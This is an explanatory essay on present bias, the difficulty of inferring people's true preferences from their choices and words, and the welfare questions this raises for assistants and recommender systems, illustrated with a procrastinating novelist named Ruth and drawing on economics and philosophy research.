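A commitment device, such as software that blocks videos after dinner, restricts a person's later choices or penalises some of them. Economists have often treated demand for such devices as evidence of present bias, since a sophisticated Ruth has a reason to buy the software and the idle talker doesn't. But a naive Ruth wouldn't buy it either, because she expects to write anyway. So declining to buy it shows little about whether someone has a bias.

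Buying commitment is weak evidence too. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited often enough over the next four weeks. A consistent person gains nothing from the condition, because she could take the certain $80 and visit just as often. Yet 64% accepted a condition of at least 8 visits, 49% accepted 12 and 32% accepted 16.

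The researchers then offered the opposite contract, which paid the $80 only to people who visited fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted. In a later summary of the study, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less. A wish for self-control can hardly explain both choices. The researchers checked that people had not confused the two offers, and concluded that many misjudge what such contracts are worth. People who took the contracts did not have a stronger estimated bias than those who refused. When the researchers told members how often they had visited and that people tend to overestimate this, fewer took the contracts for going more.

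The same experiment included a better test, also based on prices. A member who expects to visit eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay more than that for the incentive, she must value being pushed to go more often. On average, members valued each additional visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3.00. Combining such answers with actual attendance, Carrera and colleagues estimated that the average β was 0.55 but that members behaved as if they believed theirs was 0.84, which would make the typical member partially naive.

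People who do need commitment may also choose the wrong kind. In *When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment on savings accounts, low-income customers chose their own savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. The accounts raised average savings considerably, but 55% of the customers defaulted and lost money, possibly because they chose penalties too small to change their behaviour.

### The donut shop and the vegetarian cafe

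Someone who takes a longer route to avoid a donut shop is also giving something up for commitment, but it is effort instead of money. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that can use this kind of evidence. Its data are the routes that simulated people take through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat.

A walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. No simple preference explains this. If she liked donuts best, she could have gone to an identical shop nearer to her starting point, and if she liked the cafe best, she should have kept walking. Naive hyperbolic discounting does explain it. To illustrate with invented numbers, let a donut be worth 5 and a meal at the cafe 10, with k = 1. The nearer donut shop is 3 steps from the start, the one she passes is 4, and the cafe is 6. At the start, the cafe is worth 10/7 = 1.43 and the nearer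 donut 5/4 = 1.25, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the second donut shop, a donut is worth 5 and the cafe, now two steps away, is worth 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in.

Her odd route implies that if a donut is worth 5 to her, the cafe must be worth between 8.75 and 15. If the cafe were worth less, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have resisted the donut. A sophisticated walker with similar tastes foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

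The program knows neither the walker's tastes nor her type in advance. It considers many possible walkers, each defined by a set of properties θ: how much she values each place, which places she believes are open, whether she is consistent, naive or sophisticated, how steeply she discounts, and how noisy her choices are. It then applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{route}) \propto P(\text{route} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

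For each possible walker, the program calculates how likely she would be to take the observed route and multiplies this by her prior probability, which is the same for all values within fixed limits. It therefore infers tastes and biases together. For example, if the cafe is worth a lot to the walker, only steep discounting can explain why she avoids the donut shop instead of walking past it. The program also gives some probability to other explanations, such as that she took the long route because she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it had closed.

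In the most informative case, the same walker eats at the donut shop twice and reaches the cafe once, by the long route. A model that assumes only noise treats the cafe trip as random error, infers that she prefers donuts, and predicts her next choice only vaguely. The full program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, since the detour makes most sense if she values the cafe and doesn't trust herself near donuts. This probability is higher if the program starts with a lower prior probability of high noise.

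Evans and colleagues compared the program with 50 people who saw the same three trips. Of these people, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so they may have been evenly split. The similarity between 54% and the program's 0.59 is also weak evidence that they agree, because 54% is a share of people and 0.59 is the program's degree of confidence.

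Their other experiments give better support. After seeing the walker go to the cafe twice, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation of her later detours and lapses. Another 71 people saw a single trip with no background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned mistaken beliefs and ordinary tastes more often than temptation, and the program ranked the explanations similarly. The program therefore seems to reason about temptation much as people do. These experiments don't show whether people are right, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human opinion.

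### When the discount curve is known

Most methods still assume that people discount exponentially. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the standard framework in both inverse reinforcement learning and its counterpart in economics.

Using the right discount curve would not be enough to infer what a procrastinator wants. Skalse and Abate consider an observer who has unlimited data on a person's behaviour and already knows her discount curve, how noisy her choices are, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or resolute. They prove that this observer may still be unable to work out what the person would do if she discounted exponentially.

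Ruth's case shows why. Suppose the observer knows that she halves the value of anything that comes later, and works out from her choices that writing is worth −1 to her in the evening. The effort could be 6 and the later satisfaction 10, since −6 + 5 = −1. Or the effort could be 1.5 and the satisfaction 1, since −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. Without the halving, writing would gain her 4 in the first case and lose her 0.5 in the second. So the observer can't tell from her evening choices whether she would write if she weighed the future and the present equally.

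Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs of reward functions exist in nearly every environment where actions affect what happens next. They arise whenever the person discounts over a single step at a different rate from the exponential one the observer wants to apply. A binding choice made the day before could distinguish the two versions of Ruth, because committing would be worth 2 to one and −0.25 to the other. But the observer would have to assume that she neither likes nor dislikes being bound.

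Economists have had some success by adding assumptions. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives a method for recovering both β and δ from sequences of choices. The method assumes that people foresee their own present bias and does not readily extend to those who are even partly naive about it, which seems to exclude Ruth.

### How strong present bias is

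*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined the results of 86 studies. After a correction for researchers' tendency to report striking results, its estimate of β is 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards it is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias is stronger for effort than for money, and stronger still for consumption, such as food. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021), which analyzed 220 estimates, also found that the type of reward explained more of the variation than anything else, though less clearly after a similar correction.

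With a β of 0.75, Ruth would still write in the original example, because writing would be worth −6 + 7.5 = 1.5 in the evening. With an effort of 6, a bias of this size makes her break her plan only if the satisfaction is worth between 6 and 8. At the money estimate of 0.938, the range shrinks to between 6 and 6.4.

One-off tasks are different, because a naive person compares doing the task today with doing it tomorrow. Suppose Ruth has to send her manuscript to an agent, with the same effort and satisfaction and no penalty for delay. Even at a β of 0.938, sending it today is worth −6 + 9.38 = 3.38, while sending it tomorrow looks worth 0.938 × 4 = 3.75. She waits, and the next day she faces the same comparison. A person with a very mild bias can therefore postpone a task indefinitely, even when it is clearly worth doing.

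A system could not simply assign Ruth the average β. *Time Consistency* (Halevy 2015) found that at least half of the participants in experiments on choices between earlier and later rewards were time consistent. Estimating Ruth's own β from a few broken plans would also be unreliable. Strack and Taubinsky re-examined a well-known experiment on how people divide up tedious work, and found that stable differences between people explained at most 2% of the variation in how they revised their plans. The same data fit an average β anywhere from 0.66 to 1.12, depending on what one assumes about changing circumstances. A value above 1 would mean that people give the future extra weight.

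### What a perfect fit would contain

Suppose a system overcomes these difficulties and establishes that Ruth's effort is 6, her satisfaction is 10 and her β is 0.5. It can predict when she will write and what she would pay for blocking software, but the data still don't show that her β is a bias.

Researchers usually settle this by definition. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) describes present bias as a tendency to "overvalue" immediate outcomes, which presupposes a correct value. Evans and colleagues count the undiscounted value of a meal as the walker's preference. Carrera and colleagues use the more neutral term "present focus", but when they calculate welfare, they treat it as a harm people do to themselves, valued at about $4.40 per gym visit.

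A steep discount curve can be sensible. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a person who knows that a promised reward might disappear but doesn't know how high the risk is. The longer the reward survives, the lower she should judge the risk to be. If her initial uncertainty has a certain standard mathematical form, her best discount curve is hyperbolic. This would not explain Ruth's broken plans, because someone who reasoned this way would have accounted for what she was going to learn when she made her plans. But it does mean that a good fit to a hyperbolic curve is not in itself evidence of a mistake.

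In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the 0.5 could belong to Ruth's planner, as a distortion of what she values, or to her reward function, as part of what she values. If it belongs to the planner, an evening of writing is worth 4 to her. If it belongs to the reward function, writing is worth −1 when the evening comes. She behaves the same way in both cases.

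## Choosing between procrastination and obsessive focus

Suppose an assistant knows all of this about Ruth. At breakfast she planned to write, but at eight in the evening she reaches for her tablet. The assistant can open the video site or block it, and it is unclear which of her two wishes it should serve.

In some cases the answer hardly matters. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) imagines a woman who is eligible for a tax credit, isn't quite sure how to apply, and has long been meaning to do it next month. Waiting does little for her except put off the paperwork for a few more weeks, so almost any account of her interests supports helping her with the form. Ruth, however, gets something she enjoys when she puts off writing, so the accounts disagree about her case.

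### Which Ruth should the assistant serve?

Economists often side with the plan. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) argue for judging a person's choices by her "long-run utility", meaning her preferences when she considers the choice well in advance. In practice this means setting β to 1, so an evening of writing is worth −6 + 10 = 4 to Ruth, and the assistant should block the site. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that economists have no agreed criterion, and they advise their colleagues to state which one they use and check whether their conclusions hold under others.

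The main alternative in the early literature is a Pareto criterion, under which one course of action is better than another only if at least one momentary self prefers it and none objects. This criterion can't settle whether Ruth should write on a single evening, because writing is worth 2 to her at breakfast and −1 at eight. Over several evenings, however, it ranks writing every evening above never writing. On the first evening, that night's writing is worth −1 to her and each later evening's is worth 2, so with N evenings still to come the policy is worth −1 + 2N, which is positive if there is at least one more evening. Her later selves gain too, even on the last evening, because each also enjoys the satisfaction from the night before. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that the Pareto and long-run utility criteria frequently agree in this way, and they expect economists to settle on long-run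 utility as the best single criterion.

The agreement doesn't settle what to do tonight. At eight o'clock, the policy Ruth likes best is to write every evening except this one, and the next evening she will want to exempt that one too. Counting votes among her selves doesn't help either. Tomorrow's Ruth will always want tonight's Ruth to have written, since she gets the satisfaction and the effort is over, so the result depends on how many earlier and later selves someone decides to count.

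It is also unclear why a view from a distance should have more authority. Ruth is calmer at breakfast, but she may have forgotten how tired she gets after work. O'Donoghue and Rabin themselves list mispredicting one's future tastes among the things researchers confuse with present bias. If Ruth is making that mistake, her evening wish is better informed than her plan. Even if she predicts her tiredness perfectly, someone could hold that people live well when they are absorbed in the present and go wrong when they plan, because they give too little weight to effort that is still hours away.

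In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit questioned whether a person's life as a whole is the right standard. Under the self-interest theory, people should do what is best for them over their whole lives. Under the present-aim theory, they should do what best fulfils their current aims. The self-interest theory is one on which Ruth must care equally about every part of her own life but may care less about other people. Parfit thought this combination hard to defend, because if Ruth may ask why she should make sacrifices for someone else, she may also ask at eight in the evening why she should make them for herself tomorrow.

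On the present-aim theory, Ruth can have good reason to plan to write and, twelve hours later, good reason to watch videos. That may explain her rationality well enough, but it gives little guidance to an assistant that deals with her at both times. If she asks it at breakfast to lock the site and at eight in the evening to unlock it, each request is reasonable when she makes it. *Parfit's P*, a commentary on the book, explains that the theory has several versions and that Parfit preferred a "critical" one, which allows that some desires are irrational. Ruth's evening wish could count as irrational on this version, but only if someone supplies a test for irrational desires.

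One proposed test of a desire is whether it makes people's lives worse. *Do time-biases promote or frustrate wellbeing?* describes how philosophers have used this test to argue against favouring the near future, which researchers link to impulsivity, poor health and money trouble. But these are general tendencies, and Ruth's evenings of watching videos might not harm her in these ways.

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, offers a way to choose between Ruth's wishes that doesn't depend on when she has them. People have desires about their own desires. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving, while a willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. Frankfurt sides with the desire that the person wants to act on. The assistant should therefore block the site if Ruth, tablet in hand, still wants to act on her wish to write,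 and leave her alone if she is content to watch.

Frankfurt was writing about free will, and critics have asked why a desire should have more authority because it is about another desire. Ruth may want to want to write only because her friends admire discipline. The test also works badly for people who are proud of a compulsion, as many people who work too much are.

### The opposite error

Joan also writes novels. An evening off gives her 10 units of value at the time and takes away 8 later through lost progress. She multiplies the value of everything later than now by β = 1.5, whereas a present-biased person's β is below 1. In the morning, both the gain and the loss are in the future, so an evening off is worth 1.5 × (10 − 8) = 3, and she plans to take one. At eight o'clock that evening, the gain is immediate and only the loss is multiplied, so the evening off is worth 10 − 1.5 × 8 = −2.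 She works instead, and the next morning she makes the same plan again.

Under the long-run criterion, Joan should rest, because 10 − 8 = 2. A learner could still badly misjudge her if its designers had allowed only for present bias, restricting β to 1 or less. Suppose it knows that an evening off is worth 10 to her and has to infer the later cost. If β is 1, her choice to work implies a cost above 10. If β is 0.5, as for Ruth, it implies a cost above 20, because she chooses to avoid the cost even after halving it. The correction that worked for Ruth's novel therefore makes the estimate for Joan worse. The learner concludes that she is so devoted to her work that even a strong present bias cannot distract her. This conflicts with her plan to rest, since no one would plan an evening off that cost more than it was worth, so the learner has to dismiss the plan as idle talk.

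Some people do seem to behave like Joan. In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), Keinan and Kivetz use "hyperopia", the medical word for long-sightedness, to mean the habit of giving too much weight to the future. They describe earlier experiments by Kivetz and Itamar Simonson in which people chose a luxury prize over cash of equal or greater value, and explained that they would only have spent the cash on necessities. People also committed to an indulgence when it was some way off and then changed their minds when it was close, as Joan does. As with the snack experiment, consistent people whose circumstances change could produce some of these reversals, so they don't prove that anyone's β is above 1.

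### What people regret years later

Keinan and Kivetz found that people judge a past choice differently depending on how long afterwards someone asks them, so hindsight may not decide between Ruth's plan and her evening wish.

In one study, 63 people at an airport and in a park recalled a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. Each person was told whether to recall choosing work or choosing pleasure, and whether the occasion should be from the past week or from at least five years ago. Everyone then rated their regret from 1 to 7.

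| Average rating (1 to 7) | Last week | At least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Regret at having chosen work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Regret at having chosen pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Guilt, among those who chose pleasure | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Feeling of having missed out, among those who chose work | 2.9 | 4.3 |

Keinan and Kivetz's explanation is that guilt about pleasure fades, while the sense of having missed something lasts or grows. In a second study, they asked 69 students about their winter break. Students who thought about the break that had just ended mostly wished they had studied, worked or saved more, while those who thought about the previous year's break mostly wished they had travelled, spent or enjoyed themselves more. At a reunion, 24 alumni who had graduated forty years earlier regretted their self-control more than either group of students did.

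The samples are small, and none of the studies followed the same people over time. People asked to recall a choice from five years ago may pick one they remember because they regretted it. Alumni who come to a reunion may also have done well enough to be relaxed about the work they skipped, and someone who failed to graduate because he idled through his winter breaks would probably not have attended. Keinan and Kivetz limit their claim to everyday choices and accept that compulsive shoppers and lifelong smokers have good reason to regret indulging.

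Even if the pattern is real, the ratings fit two explanations. Guilt may distort people's judgement at first, so that they judge more accurately once it fades. Or, over the years, they may forget the harm the lost evenings did them but still easily imagine the parties they missed.

An assistant that tries to stay neutral by asking Ruth to think ahead would also be influencing her. *Remedying Hyperopia*, by Keinan and Kivetz, reports two field experiments, one at a shopping mall and one around Thanksgiving, in which people who anticipated their long-term regrets bought more pleasurable things and spent more. So asking Ruth how she would feel tomorrow would nudge her towards her desk, while asking how she would feel in ten years would nudge her towards the videos.

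### Rules that harden

Joan overworks because she gives the future too much weight. A person who gives it too little can overwork too, because of the methods she uses to control herself. Ainslie describes how someone who keeps giving in to impulses can adopt a personal rule, treating each choice as a precedent for all similar future choices, so that giving in tonight means giving in every night. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) criticises economists' models of self-control for leaving out this kind of struggle, which goes on while the temptation is present.

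The arithmetic is the same as for the run of evenings. Suppose Ruth makes a rule to write every evening this fortnight, has ten evenings left after tonight, and believes that a single exception would end the rule. Writing tonight is worth −1 by itself, but it also protects ten evenings worth 2 each. The total is 19, so she writes.

Ainslie has long warned that such rules can become compulsions. Suppose Ruth has a fever, and writing would take 20 units of effort instead of 6. By itself, the evening's writing is now worth −20 + 5 = −15, and even with β at 1 it would be worth −10, so on any of the views above she ought to be in bed. But she still believes that one exception would lose her the 20 units that the other evenings are worth. Adding those brings the total to 5, so she writes despite the fever. She could allow exceptions for illness, but then she would have a reason to feel slightly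 ill most evenings. This is why people who distrust themselves prefer rules with no exceptions.

Ruth's β is still 0.5, although an observer who saw only that evening would conclude that she loves writing more than her health. Ruth overworks because she undervalues the future and Joan because she overvalues it, so a system that tried to help them by adjusting β would have to raise it for Ruth and lower it for Joan.

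### Harmonious and obsessive passion

Many people work every evening and are right to. Sunstein describes a professional tennis player who doesn't find tennis much fun but wants to see how good she can get, and a man who works long, joyless hours in public service and doesn't want to do anything else. Neither is making an obvious mistake, because people care about excellence and usefulness as well as enjoyment. Sunstein proposes that outsiders should presume that people who are well informed and sufficiently free of bias are the best judges of their own good. To apply this to Joan, someone must first decide whether her 1.5 is a bias.

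Psychologists have tried to distinguish healthy from unhealthy devotion to an activity. Vallerand, Blanchard and colleagues (2003), in *Les Passions de l'Âme*, call a passion harmonious if the person takes part freely and can stop, and obsessive if she likes the activity but feels compelled to do it. They asked 539 college students to think of an activity dear to them, such as dance, hockey or the guitar, and to rate statements about it. Some statements described the activity as fitting in with the rest of the student's life, and others described it as something the student could not live without. The table shows how each kind of passion correlated with several other answers, controlling for the other kind of passion.

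| | Harmonious | Obsessive |
|---|---|---|
| Time and energy invested | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Activity is part of who I am | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Conflict with the rest of life | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Positive emotions during the activity | 0.46 | −0.02 |
| Bad feelings when unable to do it | −0.04 | 0.55 |

Both kinds of passion are associated with spending more time on an activity, so a system that counted Joan's hours at her desk could not tell which kind she had. The second row raises a problem for applying Frankfurt's test by asking people what matters most to who they are, because the students who felt compelled had the closer tie between the activity and their sense of self. Frankfurt could fairly reply that an activity can be central to someone's self-image without her endorsing its hold over her. But the assistant would then have to ask about the hold itself, and a person with an obsession may not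 describe it accurately.

Vallerand and colleagues also followed 205 football players from August to November. Harmonious passion in August predicted more good feeling in life generally by November, and obsessive passion predicted more bad feeling. They also surveyed 59 recreational cyclists in August, 17 of whom were still cycling in February, when Montreal's roads are icy and temperatures of −13°C are common. The winter cyclists had averaged 4.47 out of 7 for obsessive passion in August, against 2.83 for the others. In the summer the two groups had cycled 9.7 and 9.6 hours a week, so nobody could have told them apart by how much they rode. Vallerand and colleagues regard winter cycling as ill-advised, but some of the 17 may have weighed the risk and thought the ride worth it.

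Their study of gamblers depends less on an outsider's opinion. It compared 71 regular visitors to the Montreal Casino with 75 people who had just asked the casino to bar them. Those who asked to be barred scored 5.12 for obsessive passion, compared with 2.93 for the regulars, and the groups did not differ significantly in harmonious passion. The people who asked to be barred had to recall how they felt before they decided to stop, and the decision may have affected their memory. Still, someone who asks a casino to refuse her entry has shown quite clearly that she wants to lose her desire to gamble. Joan has made no such request about her writing, and people are more likely to praise a writer for working every night than to give her a reason to want to stop.

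### The self-torturer

In all the cases so far, the mistake, if there is one, happens on a particular evening. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man whose mistake doesn't happen at any particular time. He wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (no current) to 1,000 (agony). Once a week he may move up one setting in return for $10,000, and he can never go back down. Each week it seems reasonable to take the money, since he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. At the end he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly return it all to be at 0 again.

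The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou has argued that much procrastination has this structure. No single evening decides whether Ruth's novel gets written. If she skips tonight, she will have a pleasant evening and the book will not be noticeably worse. The same is true tomorrow, and after ten years of such evenings she has no novel. This can happen even if she has no present bias (β = 1), in which case a system that corrects for her discounting would not change the outcome.

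Overwork can have the same structure. If Joan spends one more evening at her desk, she adds a page and does no noticeable harm to her marriage or her back.

This is a serious problem for a system that learns a reward function. If each setting gets a number and the man values each setting above the one before it, setting 1,000 must get the highest number. A system trained on his weekly choices would therefore infer that he most wants setting 1,000, with its agony and its money. If the data also included him choosing setting 0 over setting 1,000 when offered the two directly, no set of numbers would fit all 1,001 choices. Under the noisy choice formula, the best fit would give every setting the same value, because each setting has won one comparison and lost one. The system would then infer that he cares about neither pain nor money and chooses at random.

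One popular solution is for the man to decide in advance to stop at a reasonable setting, such as 20, and stick to that plan. But when he reaches setting 20, setting 21 is better by his own standards, which gives him a reason to revise the plan. He then needs some other reason to stick to it.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman drop the idea of a precise stopping point. They call a project vague if it has no definite point of completion. Living without serious pain is a vague project, and writing a good novel plausibly is too. Someone with such a project must do enough for it over time, but she doesn't have to work on it on any particular evening. Ruth can therefore go wrong over the year without going wrong on any single night. Tenenbaum's *The Vice of Procrastination* makes a related point by treating long-term projects as ordinary actions. On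 this view, writing a novel is one very long action, which Ruth is performing badly.

Critics suspect that the puzzle is only a version of the old paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, yet removing them all does. If so, the puzzle may come from the vagueness of words such as "pain", and the standard theory of rational choice could survive. Either way, a machine that has to act cannot find Ruth's error by scoring her evenings one at a time. It has to judge whole months, so someone must say roughly how many evenings of writing are enough.

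### How much imagination is a finished book worth?

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong says that wanting to avoid procrastination is good, but not if it reduces imagination too much. He says it isn't clear how to weigh the two. To keep his model simple, he lets higher-order preferences override lower ones, so a further preference for imagination could overrule part of the wish to stop procrastinating.

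Suppose that blocking the video site would give Ruth forty more finished pages a year but two fewer ideas for later books, because some of her ideas come while she is doing nothing useful. A long enough experiment could in principle measure both effects, but whether the trade is good depends on how many pages an idea is worth. If each idea is worth fifteen pages, she gains the equivalent of ten pages. If each is worth twenty-five, she loses the equivalent of ten.

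The assistant could ask Ruth for the figure. She says fifteen at breakfast with a deadline coming, and twenty-five on a Sunday night after an idle evening that gave her a new character. Both answers accurately report what she thinks at the time, and more questions would produce more such reports. The assistant needs a rule for choosing between them, and the long-run criterion, Parfit's theory and Frankfurt's test give different rules.

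The assistant will also have more evidence of the harm from procrastination than of the harm from blocking a site. Ruth knows when she misses a deadline and regrets it, and the assistant can record the date. But if the block keeps her from having an idea, nobody finds out. A system that learned from her complaints would learn about the unwritten pages but not the lost ideas, so it would keep tightening the block.

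## When what people say and what they do disagree

A system that learned from how Ruth spends her evenings and ignored her complaints would have no reason to block the video site. Her words and actions support different policies, and researchers have found good reasons to distrust both.

### Choices as evidence

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that economists study what buyers choose instead of guessing what they think. If a shopper picks one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the one she picked. Her choices yield a ranking only if they are consistent. Samuelson's condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who chooses X when Y is available never chooses Y when X is available.

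Suppose coffee costs $2 and a bun $1, and a shopper buys four coffees and two buns for $10. Two coffees and five buns would have cost $9, so she has revealed that she prefers the first basket. The next month coffee costs $1 and a bun $2. She now buys two coffees and five buns for $12, although four coffees and two buns would have cost only $8. She has broken the axiom, and no single ranking of the baskets explains both purchases. A stronger axiom covers chains of choices by requiring that a shopper who picks X over Y and Y over Z never picks Z over X.

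Sensible people break the weak axiom too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. Another visitor would rather stay for tea than go home, but leaves when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. In both cases the extra option changes what it means to choose the others. An analyst can restore consistency by treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different goods, but with enough such distinctions almost any behaviour becomes consistent.

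People can also satisfy the axiom while acting against their own wishes. If Ruth has the same two options every evening, her three evenings of writing violate the axiom. If she had watched videos on all thirty evenings, her choices would have been consistent, however much she regretted them. Consistency shows that some ranking fits a person's choices, but the person may not endorse that ranking.

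A choice can also misrepresent what someone wants for ordinary reasons. She may not know about a better option, or may not be able to afford it. She may act from habit. She may follow a tradition or a moral rule even when it leaves her worse off, which is why the economist Amartya Sen argued that choices are a poor guide to people's own welfare. Some preferences never show up in choices, so someone has to ask about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, for example, that people prefer winning one lottery prize to winning another but can't choose which one they win.

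### Asking people what they would pay

In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) divide market researchers' methods into direct and indirect ones. In a direct method, the researcher asks people, "What is the most you would pay for this?" In an indirect method, such as conjoint analysis, the researcher asks people many times to choose one of several products that differ in price and other features, then calculates from their choices how much each feature is worth to them.

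To check the answers, researchers need to know the most each person would pay. An ordinary sale doesn't reveal this, since someone who buys a $10 lamp might have paid $40. One solution is a lottery named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. Suppose Ruth says she would pay up to $12 for software that blocks videos. The researcher draws a price at random. If it is $12 or less, she must buy at that price, and if it is higher, she can't buy. Her best strategy is to tell the truth. If the software is worth $12 to her and she says $15, she might have to pay $14 for it, and if she says $9, she might miss the chance to buy it for $10.

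When no money changes hands, people have much less reason to answer accurately. They can forget that their budget is limited, understate what they would pay in the hope of keeping shop prices low, or name a generous sum for a good cause to impress the interviewer.

The wording of a question also matters, even when people answer honestly. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a survey of American smartphone users in which more than half felt that they used their phone too much, but most also felt that it made their life better. Both answers can be true, but a system that asked only one of these questions would conclude either that people want to use their phones less or that phones do them good, depending on which it asked.

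### How far stated payments exceed real ones

Hypothetical bias is economists' term for the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt pooled 77 studies of consumer goods and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. The gap was wider for expensive products. Indirect methods produced overstatements about 10 percentage points larger than direct questions did, although many textbooks recommend indirect methods because they resemble real shopping.

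Other reviews, which also cover public goods or health care, report larger gaps. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies. In the median comparison, the stated payment was 1.35 times the real one. The mean was 2.60 because a few ratios were very high, up to 25. The bias also grew with the stated amount. Their model predicts almost no gap when people say they would pay $10 and a ratio of two when they say $32.50. Kanya, Saghera and colleagues (2019), in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, found an average ratio of 3.2 across 159 comparisons, and 1.79 when they statistically pooled the ratios of average payments. They warn that many studies changed more than whether the money was real.

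A system could not correct for this bias by dividing everyone's answers by a fixed number. If Ruth said the blocking software was worth $30 to her, the three averages of 1.21, 1.79 and 3.2 would turn her answer into about $25, $17 or $9. Researchers also disagree on which questions reduce the bias. Murphy and colleagues found less of it when people chose among options than when they named a sum, which is hard to reconcile with the poor results for indirect methods in the later review. They add that no theory explains the bias, so it is hard to know which of its apparent causes are real.

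The term "hypothetical bias" also favors what people do over what they say. Murphy and colleagues assume that real payments measure the true value, so they count any difference as an error in what people said. This makes sense for a company forecasting juicer sales, but less sense for someone with $20 left this month who says that a medicine is worth $50 to her and doesn't buy it. Her decision not to buy reflects how little money she has, so her answer may be better evidence of what the medicine is worth to her.

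### A user with two sides

Researchers who study online platforms often assume the reverse, that the behaviour is the error. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. Refilling whatever empties fastest works well for salad but badly for chips, which guests may keep eating when they would rather stop.

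A recommender system, the software that decides which posts or videos a user sees next, is in the host's position. It usually ranks items by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, replies or time spent, on the assumption that people engage with what they want.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each video has a probability p of hooking her impulsive side, in which case she watches the next one without thinking. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether to go on. After each video there is a probability q that her reflective side still wants more. Until it has had enough, a video is worth v to it on average, and after that further videos are worth nothing. Each video also takes up time in which she could have done something worth W. The expected number of videos in a visit, T, and the expected value of the visit to her reflective side, S,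 are then

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The left-hand term in each formula covers the part of the visit she wants, which lasts 1/(1−q) videos on average and gains her v − W per video. The right-hand term covers the overrun, which lasts p/(1−p) videos on average and loses her W per video. If S would be negative, her reflective side foresees this and she doesn't visit, so both quantities are zero.

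Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9 for Ruth. The table shows what happens as the platform picks videos that are harder to stop watching.

| Chance that a video hooks her (p) | Videos per visit | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 13 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As p rises, the platform records longer and longer visits until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, if the platform can change only p, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with no value.

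Suppose instead that the platform makes its videos more interesting, so that q rises to 14/15 while p stays at 0. Her visits again last 15 videos, but each visit is now worth 7.5 to her. The platform can't tell from the length of her visits whether it has made them much better or worthless.

Removing every hook can also leave Ruth worse off, because videos that are hard to stop watching are sometimes better. If v rises with p, from 1.5 at p = 0 towards 1.9 at p = 1, her visits are worth most when p is 1/2. She then watches 11 videos and gains 6, compared with 5 when nothing hooks her. But engagement keeps growing as p rises further, and peaks at about 19 videos, where her gain is again zero.

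These failures can happen without greed. In the model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, and a charity that re-ranked people's feeds using the same data would fail in the same way. Real platforms may have worse motives. Allcott and colleagues note that *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a March 2026 court decision, found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

The model may be too optimistic for someone like Ruth, because it assumes that her reflective side knows what an average visit is worth. If she expected to stop as soon as she'd had enough, she would keep visiting when p was 9/10. She would watch 19 videos and lose 4 on each visit, and because she wouldn't quit, the platform would get no warning.

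Kleinberg and colleagues state that they treat the reflective side's preferences as the user's actual ones. Economists who judge a procrastinator by her long-run plans make a similar normative assumption. If Ruth's impulsive side counted too, some of the overrun would benefit her, and the numbers in the value column would change.

### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

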